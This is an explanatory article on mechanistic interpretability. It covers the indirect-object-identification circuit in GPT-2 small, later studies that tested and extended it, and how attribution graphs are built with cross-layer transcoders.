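They then repeated path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had barely affected the logits were now among the main contributors. They kept the eight with the largest effects, excluding heads that already belonged to another class, and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and one attends more to the first "John". The last, 9.7, attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

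Like the backups, the negative name movers compensated. They became less negative, and 10.7 even began to favour the right answer. By the notebook's estimate, 10.7 alone multiplies the odds of "John" over "Mary" by about seven in the intact model. The negative heads also lower the score of the correct next token in sequences of repeated random tokens, so their behaviour isn't specific to names.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so teaches it to work without them. They had no direct evidence for this. Whatever the cause, the backup heads show that ablation can understate what a head does, because other heads may take over its role once it is removed.

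### Three tests of the circuit

To test a circuit C, the researchers mean-ablated every head outside it and measured the average logit difference, F(C). F(M) is the same average for the full model.

The team first averaged each head's output over IOI sentences. Replacing a duplicate-token head's output with this average removed the information about which name was repeated, but kept the signal that some name was. Ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads therefore seemed to do little damage. The team then switched to averages over sentences with three different names, which don't carry that signal.

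**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit performs as well as the model:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

A smaller gap is better, unlike with the ratio that Arora and colleagues use. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of that difference. The right name was about 35 times as likely as the wrong one in the full model and about 22 times as likely in the circuit.

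A circuit can pass this test and still omit half the explanation. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either would be perfectly faithful alone. **Completeness** therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this gap should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the example, let K be the circuit the researcher found. Removing K leaves nothing of C, but the model still has the other copy, so the gap is large.

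Twenty-six heads have about 67 million possible subsets, far too many to test. The team tried random sets and whole classes, such as all the name movers, and found only small gaps. Then they searched for sets with large gaps by building up K one head at a time. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.) One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The others also mixed several classes, and the team couldn't say what the sets had in common or what the circuit was missing.

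**Minimality** checks that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which removing v as well makes a clear difference:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The set K is needed because heads can be redundant. Removing one S-inhibition head, for example, might have little effect while the other three still work. So to test head 7.9, the team first removed the other three, which left a logit difference of 0.92, and then removed 7.9 too, which left 0.24. That drop of 0.68 is 19% of the full model's logit difference. By this measure, every head in the circuit had an effect of at least 1%, but some were barely above that. Removing backup head 9.0 lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, as did removing backup head 11.9.

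The researchers also tested a naive circuit, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three fuzzy ones. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it did better on that measure. But it did much worse when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them, which is the best evidence that the additional heads belong in the circuit. When they searched for the worst sets to remove, the two circuits had similarly large gaps.

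The tests support the main path from the repeated name to the answer. But the worst-case completeness result is a serious failure, because the circuit can't reliably predict what the model will do after several of its heads are removed.

### Fooling the model with a second Mary

An explanation should also predict mistakes. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to answer wrongly. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses, so that both names appeared twice. As a control, they used a similar sentence about John.

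| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence wasn't itself the problem. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness by trial and error, without knowing about the circuit.

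The same result shows that the three-step algorithm is incomplete. When both names are repeated, the algorithm discards both and has no name left to output, yet the model still preferred "Mary" about 77% of the time. The S-inhibition heads here attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The team could not study this behavior with the original templates.

### 26 heads or 28?

Versions of the paper differ on the number of heads. The first version posted online, in November 2022, gives 26 heads in seven classes, which matches its list of individual heads. The abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper for 2023, gives 28, also in seven classes.

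The higher number, 28, doesn't seem to reflect later discoveries, since a nearly identical abstract for a 2022 NeurIPS workshop also gives it. Neither abstract lists the heads. The difference most likely comes from the backup class. The researchers included heads whose effect exceeded 2% after the name movers were removed, and they described this boundary as arbitrary. The TransformerLens notebook records one revision to the class, in which the team added head 9.0 and removed 11.3. According to the researchers, the exact choice of backups doesn't significantly change how the circuit behaves. The better figure to use is 26, because readers can check it head by head.

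### What did free weights contribute?

The team didn't need OpenAI's permission to study the internals of GPT-2 small or publish what it found. Yao and Prakash list the first author, Kevin Wang, as a Harvard freshman who did the work at Redwood. Someone in that position would have had little chance of getting access to the internals of a company's commercial model.

The model's small size was just as important, because it let the researchers test all 144 heads instead of guessing which ones to examine. Once the first outputs are saved, path patching takes two more runs per head for each pair of sentences. With 200 pairs, testing every head against one receiver takes about 58,000 runs on very short texts, which is manageable for a model this small. Olsson and colleagues, by contrast, found it impractical to ablate every head in their largest model.

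Openness made the greatest difference after publication. The TransformerLens notebook loads GPT-2 small with a few lines of code and runs in a web browser on a rented processor. Its analysis is deliberately quick, using only eight prompts, but it recovers the outline of the circuit. The model shows no ability to choose the right name until layer 7, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the attention heads in layer 9. Patching the residual stream shows that the important information is at the second "John" in early layers, then at the final "to" after layers 7 and 8. Patching individual heads identifies 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 early on, all four S-inhibition heads in the middle, and 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10 near the end. The analysis misses the backup heads, as expected, because it leaves the name movers in place.

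Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because earlier studies had already mapped the heads. GPT-2 small got 79.7% of that paper's prompts right, while in the 2022 study it scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. The results probably differ because the two studies used different prompts or defined success differently.

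The downloaded weights came from the end of training, so they couldn't show when the circuit developed or whether dropout created the backups. In Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Arthur Conmy, one of the IOI researchers, suggests tracing the circuit's development in Stanford's Mistral models, which all seem to do the task the same way.

### What the study left unexplained

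All 26 parts of the circuit are attention heads. Starting with attention heads was reasonable, since the task consists mostly of moving a name from one position to another. But the MLP layers kept running during all three tests, so the 87% figure is for the 26 heads plus every MLP layer in the model.

Knocking out the first of those layers, MLP 0, reverses the sign of the logit difference, so the model gives the wrong name the higher logit. The notebook suggests that MLP 0 mainly finishes converting tokens into a form that later layers can use, in which case removing it would hurt performance on almost any task. Knocking out any one of the other MLP layers does little, but knocking out all of them together takes the logit difference to −1.1. So they must contribute something as a group, but the study doesn't establish what.

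The researchers also didn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or how the position signal encodes a distance. A weight analysis like the one Elhage and colleagues did on induction heads would have tested whether the duplicate-token heads compare tokens and copy positions, but the researchers didn't have time to do one.

Another limitation is that the circuit describes average behaviour across fifteen similar templates, a small sample of the ways English can mention two people. The logit difference had a standard deviation of about 40% across prompts, for which the team had no good explanation. Different templates may use slightly different circuits. The team chose IOI largely because it looked like a clean algorithm with a one-word answer, so the task is probably easier to explain than most of what GPT-2 does.

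The researchers also did not show that other models solve the task in the same way. They looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a small set of heads that directly affected the logits, but some of these heads attended to neither name. Conmy notes in Nanda's walkthrough that GPT-Neo, an open model the same size as GPT-2 small, does the task through a combination of MLP layers instead.

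## Did the GPT-2 circuit hold up when others examined it?

Later studies found the circuit's heads, or close counterparts, at work on other prompts, in another task and in other models. But the 87% faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers run the test, and the three-step algorithm doesn't explain what GPT-2 small does when both names repeat.

Most of this work came from universities, non-profits and unaffiliated researchers, who needed only public weights. Not all of it was independent, since Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the original study, also worked on two of the follow-ups.

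### Automating the search

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. The algorithm treats the model as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 small has about 32,900 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately.

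1. Pair each ordinary sentence with a corrupted one, here a sentence with three different names.
2. Start at the output and take its incoming edges one at a time. Replace the value on the edge with its value from the corrupted sentence.
3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining graph. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
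4. Repeat for each earlier component until the search reaches the input.

Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.10. ACDC deletes an edge if removing it raises the divergence to 0.12, but keeps it if removing it raises the divergence to 0.30.

On 50 sentences from one IOI template, ACDC took eight minutes on a single Nvidia A100 processor. It found nine of the 26 heads in the hand-found circuit and no others, and the researchers report that these nine were sufficient for the task.

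A much lower threshold kept 443 edges and brought in the negative name movers, along with heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that the original study hadn't listed. These extra heads aren't necessarily mistakes, because Conmy and colleagues warn that the circuit found by hand probably includes some unnecessary edges and omits some important ones.

The results also depended on the settings. The researchers scored how well ACDC separated the hand-found circuit's edges from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.87 with KL divergence, but 0.59 with the logit difference. When it used KL divergence but replaced values with zeros instead of corrupted ones, it scored 0.54.

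### Faster searches with gradients

ACDC has to run the model for every edge it tests, and its larger searches took hours. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once:

estimated effect = (corrupted value − normal value) × slope of the metric

A single backward pass through the model computes all the slopes, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of edges. But a slope measured at one point can give a wrong estimate. Suppose the logit difference rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 2, then stays flat. If the normal value is 4 and the corrupted value is 0, the true effect is −2, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 4 is zero.

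Integrated gradients address this by averaging the slope at several points along the way. At 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 the slopes are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. Multiplying by −4 gives the correct answer, −2.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared these approaches on IOI. It measured the faithfulness of each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. The score is the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best.

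| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, edge by edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Exact patching did badly on Qwen, possibly because it is so slow that the team used fewer examples. It also tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

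These scores are little help in judging small circuits. A method would still score 0.03 if its circuits recovered nothing with less than 3% of the edges and everything with more. The hand-found circuit has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the total, in Conmy and colleagues' version.

Results at a fixed small size look much worse. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an attribution-patching circuit with 5% of GPT-2's edges had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it, and −0.62 on three-person sentences. The circuit barely worked on its own sentences, so poor transfer isn't the main problem.

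Methods are still improving. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on MIB, found that combining several methods helped, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

### Why would a head lower the right answer?

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of "Mary" even though it is correct. The original researchers guessed that these heads hedge the model's predictions. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found a more specific explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text.

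After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small tend to predict "love" again. In response, head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The same process makes the model worse at IOI, because the name movers promote the correct answer, "Mary", which also appears earlier in the sentence, and 10.7 lowers its logit too.

The researchers checked both halves of this account against the head's weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token made its logit one of the ten that fell most. For 95.7%, predicting the token made the head attend to it more than to any other.

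They then stripped the head down to these two behaviours and ran the model on web text:

effect explained = 1 − (divergence with the stripped-down head / divergence with the head ablated)

The result was 76.9%. This claim is much broader than any the original study made about its heads, because it covers general text instead of fifteen templates. It still doesn't show when the head acts strongly or weakly.

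Copy suppression also partly explains why knocking out all three name movers barely hurt performance in the original study. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later heads to the two negative heads.

The backup heads instead attend to a name less when the name movers are copying it and more when the name movers are removed. The signal that controls this is still mostly unexplained. The original researchers suspected that dropout created the backups. Copy suppression also occurs, more weakly, in Pythia models trained without dropout, so at least this form of compensation doesn't require dropout.

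### The same heads on a different task

A circuit for one kind of sentence would be of limited use if every task had its own circuit. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for overlap between the circuits for two tasks. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on the second task.

They first repeated the IOI analysis on the larger model and found the same kinds of component. Unlike its counterparts in GPT-2 small, negative head 19.1 helps the model answer correctly, because it attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John", the wrong answer. It was the most important head for the logit difference.

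In the second task, Colored Objects, GPT-2 medium is given a list of items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of one of them. After one worked example, it always named one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

The top 2% of heads at each stage of the two circuits came to 32 heads, and both tasks used 25 of them (78%). IOI alone used three inhibition heads and the negative head. Colored Objects alone used three "content gatherer" heads, which pass information to the mover heads about the object in question. When the researchers stopped those three from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to the rate expected from guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers had almost no effect.

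The researchers then tried to make the second circuit behave more like the first by forcing the three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours.

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The mover heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts. The researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, so this isn't a practical way to improve the model. But the result is good evidence that the link between inhibition heads and mover heads works outside sentences about names.

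Circuits don't always overlap in this way. Merullo and colleagues note that GPT-2 small's circuit for comparing years shares essentially no heads with its IOI circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly concludes that reuse can occur but researchers shouldn't assume it in a new setting.

### Following the circuit through training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues used the 154 public snapshots of each Pythia model to find out when the circuit forms. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using attribution patching with integrated gradients because exact patching would have been too slow.

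The smallest model never learned IOI. In the others, name movers appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion training tokens, during or just before the rise in performance. Larger models didn't learn IOI much sooner, and the two largest Pythia models (6.9 and 12 billion parameters) learned it more slowly than the mid-sized ones.

Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over its role, and the model continued to do the task.

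To see whether the algorithm had changed too, the team scored each of its steps:

importance = damage from ablating the step's heads / damage from ablating every head that could contribute

If cutting the S-inhibition heads off from the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.5, and cutting off all earlier heads lowers it by 2, the score is 1.5/2, or 75%. The scores were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed fairly stable from the circuit's formation to the end of training.

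The circuit differed somewhat between models. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, it lacked the duplicate-token heads found in larger models' circuits. Pythia's copy-suppression heads helped by lowering the wrong name's score, unlike those in GPT-2 small.

This is the best evidence that the circuit isn't an accident of one training run. But the team looked for heads that fit roles already known from GPT-2, so a different mechanism could account for some of the remaining effect. The models also all came from one family and were trained on the same data. Conmy reports that GPT-Neo relies on MLP layers for this task, which suggests that the pattern isn't universal.

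### What does 87% faithfulness mean?

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders recalculated the original circuit's score while changing seemingly minor details of the test.

| Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate heads outside the circuit | Ablate edges outside the circuit | Much higher |
| Use average values from other sentences | Use values from one other sentence | Lower |
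| Treat each token position separately | Ignore position | Lower |
| Average over about seven sentences per template | Average over more | Higher |
| Average the logit differences, then take a percentage | Take a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

For the last row, suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the first method gives 100%. The individual percentages are 75% and 200%, which the second method averages to 137.5%.

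The first row is more worrying. Wang and colleagues proposed particular connections between heads, so ablating edges tests their hypothesis more directly. With token positions kept separate, that test gave a median well above 100%, which means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the model does. That is also a mismatch.

Scores also varied widely between individual sentences. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many sentences. It also scored higher when the repeated name came first. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which traced IOI through learned features, likewise found subtle differences between the two name orders, though its results otherwise agreed closely with the head-level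 circuit.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps define the task, and they don't conclude that the circuit is wrong. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves what those sentences have in common, including the expectation that a name comes next. Zero ablation removes that too. A circuit that only chooses between names should therefore pass a test that uses averages, but may fail one that uses zero ablation.

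Miller and colleagues showed the same effect in tiny transformers built to run known programs. Conmy and colleagues' search algorithms had seemed to miss part of one program. The missing edge carried only information about position, which was identical in every input, so swapping values between inputs never changed it. When Miller and colleagues corrected the reference circuit to match this kind of ablation, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

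They advise testing edges with edge ablations and stating exactly which task the circuit should perform. Mueller and colleagues partly adopted this advice in MIB by fixing the corrupted partner for every sentence. They also split faithfulness into two scores, one for how well a circuit does the task and another for how closely it matches the model. Dropping the negative heads might improve the first score but worsen the second. These rules make methods easier to compare, but they don't establish which ablation is correct.

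### When both names repeat

The original researchers had shown that an extra mention of "Mary" misleads GPT-2 small, but tested only the full model. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit on such sentences too, such as one with "Mary was happy" added after the clause about the store.

The three-step algorithm should fail here, yet the circuit did better than the model, as the logit differences show:

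| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | Not needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit's success was a side effect of the test. Ablating everything outside the circuit leaves the duplicate-token heads active only at the second "John", so they can't detect that "Mary" also repeats. The S-inhibition heads then suppress only "John", and the name movers pick "Mary". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

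Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new sentences and found the same 26 heads in the same roles, with no new heads. Adding 10 edges from the second "Mary" brought the circuit to about 77% of the model's logit difference, and adding 10 more from the third brought it to about 79% on the longest sentences.

The list of heads generalised well, but the three-step description of their function did not. The model seems to weigh competing signals about both names. Word order affects the outcome, partly through previous-token head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name came first. Both the model and the expanded circuit do better when that name is "Mary". It is still unclear how the model resolves these competing signals.

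### A standard test, but not a settled answer key

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the IOI study the standard for tracing a circuit by hand. Researchers also use it to test new methods. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses IOI as its main benchmark, partly because of the task's "clear ground truth". That phrase fits the correct name in each sentence, which nobody disputes, but it is too strong for the list of heads and edges in the circuit.

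MIB's circuit comparison avoids the problem by grading circuits against the model's behaviour instead of against the 26 heads. For tests that require knowing the correct edges, it uses a separate model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. On that model, the two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.71 and 0.81 at identifying the correct edges, compared with 0.44 for random choices.

GPT-2 small is now a narrow test. It gets 92% of MIB's IOI questions right, but only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions and none of the addition problems. Methods that work on GPT-2 small still need testing on larger models.

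The roles of individual heads are now established enough for other experiments to build on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which studies how models compensate for damage, uses the published circuit and head 10.7 because earlier researchers had already assigned their roles, so its team couldn't choose roles to suit the theory.

A circuit can match the model's average logit difference and still make mistakes on different sentences than the model does. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the published IOI circuit as a reference and searches for combinations of heads and token positions that better reproduce the model's choices, including its errors.

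## How is an attribution graph built?

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the kind of attribution graph that Anthropic used to map how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another on a single prompt. They developed the method largely on 18L, a smaller in-house model with 18 layers. They say its core logic is essentially the same as that of an earlier method, which outside researchers had developed on GPT-2 and Pythia.

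### Transcoders in GPT-2

MLP layers had been the obstacle. Researchers could already split the activations on either side of an MLP layer into features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features. But a feature before the layer affects a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Patching or gradients could measure the overall effect, but only for one input. For example, they might show that a feature for Polish surnames triggered a later feature on one prompt, but not whether English surnames would trigger it too.

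Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by training a second network to imitate the whole layer. Their transcoder takes the MLP layer's input, x, and predicts its output:

activations = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec × activations + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

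loss = ‖true output − predicted output‖² + λ × (sum of activations)

The second term pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

Because the nonlinearity is now inside the features, the direct influence of one feature on a later one at the same position is a simple product:

influence = activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder · the later feature's encoder)

Only the activation depends on the prompt. The product of the two vectors is fixed once training ends, so it describes a connection that holds for any text. For influence between positions, the researchers also multiplied by a head's attention weight, which they treated as given, and by its OV matrix.

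"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" describes transcoders trained on GPT-2 small and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using computers at Yale. In a blind comparison on the smaller Pythia model, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. They also tried to identify GPT-2 features without reading the text that activated them. They traced one feature's inputs back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations, then confirmed this by reading the text.

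Error nodes also have a precedent in open models. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features in Pythia-70M. The SAEs failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and the researchers kept this remainder in the circuit as error nodes. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while a circuit of ordinary neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. The comparison is unfair to neurons, because one error node can hold a whole vector of unexplained activity. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

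### Features that write to several layers

Ameisen and colleagues' main change was to let a feature write to more than one layer. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

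Here x^ℓ is the residual stream, a^ℓ is the list of feature activations and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values up to a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The prediction for layer 3 is therefore a sum of contributions from active features in layers 1, 2 and 3.

The team trained all the layers together on a loss with two parts:

reconstruction = sum over layers of ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²

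sparsity = λ × sum over all features of tanh(c × ‖decoder‖ × activation)

In the first part, y^ℓ is the true MLP output. In the second, the decoder is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and c is a setting. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore approximates the number of active features.

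A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the explanation by letting each feature write to several layers. Models often keep a piece of information available by amplifying it layer after layer, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature each time. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders for 18L produced a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them with features in layer 1. In a pair of graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A shorter path is easier to read and has fewer places where a missing feature could break it.

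### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

The replacement model uses the CLT's prediction in place of every MLP output, while its attention layers run normally. Small errors build up because each layer's features receive a residual stream that earlier errors have altered.

To study a particular prompt, the team therefore builds a local replacement model, which differs in two ways:

1. It adds back the reconstruction error, meaning the true MLP output minus the CLT's prediction, at every layer and position. These errors are constants taken from the original model's run on the prompt.
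2. It freezes the attention weights at their values from that run, along with the factors that normalisation uses to rescale the stream.

The local model then gives exactly the same activations and logits as the original. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because even a useless CLT would produce it, with the error terms supplying everything the CLT missed.

Freezing leaves each feature's activation function as the only nonlinearity, so the input to a feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. These contributions are the edges of the graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate next tokens. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer already cover 95% of the probability.

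For a source feature s and a target t:

edge = activation of s × virtual weight from s to t

The virtual weight sums the contributions of every path from the source's decoders to the target's encoder through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. One backward pass from a target computes all of that target's incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a backward trace stops when it reaches one.

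### An example with three features

This example reuses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", with invented numbers. A "Colosseum" feature has activation 4 at the word "Colosseum". At the final "in", an "Italy" feature and a "say Rome" feature are active.

Suppose one attention head at "in" gives half its attention to "Colosseum". Suppose also that the Colosseum feature's decoder, after passing through that head's OV matrix, has a dot product of 1.0 with the Italy feature's encoder. The virtual weight is then 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5, and the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

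| From | To | Calculation | Edge | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Colosseum" token | Colosseum feature | Given | 4.0 | 100% |
| Colosseum feature | Italy feature | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 | 80% |
| Error nodes | Italy feature | Given | 0.5 | 20% |
| Colosseum feature | Say Rome feature | 4 × 0.25 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Italy feature | Say Rome feature | 2.5 × 1.2 | 3.0 | 60% |
| Error nodes | Say Rome feature | Given | 1.0 | 20% |
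| Italy feature | "Rome" logit | 2.5 × 0.4 | 1.0 | 25% |
| Say Rome feature | "Rome" logit | 5 × 0.6 | 3.0 | 75% |

The edges into the Italy feature add up to its activation, 2.5, and the edges into the "say Rome" feature add up to its activation, 5. Together, the two features contribute 4 to the logit of "Rome".

To find how much a node influences the answer, multiply the shares along each path and add the paths together. The Colosseum feature has three:

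- through Italy and then say Rome: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.36
- through Italy, then straight to the logit: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20
- through say Rome only: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15

The graph's replacement score is 0.71. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines this score as the fraction of influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the answer without passing through an error node. The error nodes account for the other 0.29.

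A researcher can also use the graph to predict the effect of switching off a feature. Without the Colosseum feature, the Italy feature's input falls from 2.5 to 0.5. If both later features have a threshold of 0.8, the Italy feature switches off, the "say Rome" feature falls to 1.0, and the contribution to the logit falls from 4 to 0.6.

### Pruning the graph and grouping its features

A real prompt has about a hundred active features at each token position, and even a short one can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by calculating influence as in the example, ignoring whether an edge is positive or negative. If A is a matrix of every node's input shares, A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and the total is

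B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth as many nodes and 1/500 as many edges.

A looser threshold keeps more detail but makes the graph harder to read. For one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph accounts for, with pruned nodes counted here as errors. A looser setting raised the score to 0.87 but left 236 nodes.

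People then label each feature based on the text that activates it, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. They combine features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", 18L continues with "DAG". Three of its features respond to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation, but the team grouped them together because only the word's first letter matters here. The team also tried to automate this step, but no method covered all the groupings it needed.

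The published diagrams are simpler still. They show the parts the researchers found most noteworthy and often leave out necessary but dull ones, such as features that activate on maths problems. The team chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, so the scores for full graphs don't apply to them.

### Testing the graph in the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the team tests it by changing features in the original model. This is difficult with a CLT because each feature writes to many layers. If the change at layer 2 would have caused the one at layer 3 anyway, adding the feature's decoder vectors at both layers could count the same effect twice. To avoid this, the team calculates the altered MLP outputs once for a range of layers, holds them at those values and lets only the later layers respond, a method it calls constrained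 patching. Attention stays frozen here too.

For the acronym, the researchers reversed the sign of whole groups of features. Reversing either the "Digital" group or the "Analytics" group weakened the features that promote "DA", as the graph predicted. 18L completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph for this prompt has two parallel routes, one from the word "sport" and one from Jordan's name. Suppressing the features at the start of either route had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other route.

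These tests are less demanding than they look. With attention frozen, the experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct edge between two features, because it measures the same linear connection that the graph does. Only the indirect effects are informative. The team also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. To change the answer, it often had to push a feature well below zero instead of switching it off. Reversing the one feature that promotes continuations with "A" as their second letter had little effect, but the effect became visible at five times that strength.

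### How closely does the replacement match the model?

The two Anthropic models gave quite different results.

| Largest CLT | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | In-house research model | Production model |
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |

The most interesting findings come from Haiku, but the method reproduces Haiku less well than 18L. Haiku's CLT has almost twice the error of 18L's, despite having three times as many features.

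For 18L, the replacement model gives the same top next token as the original 50% of the time. The team measured this often-quoted figure on tokens that 18L predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

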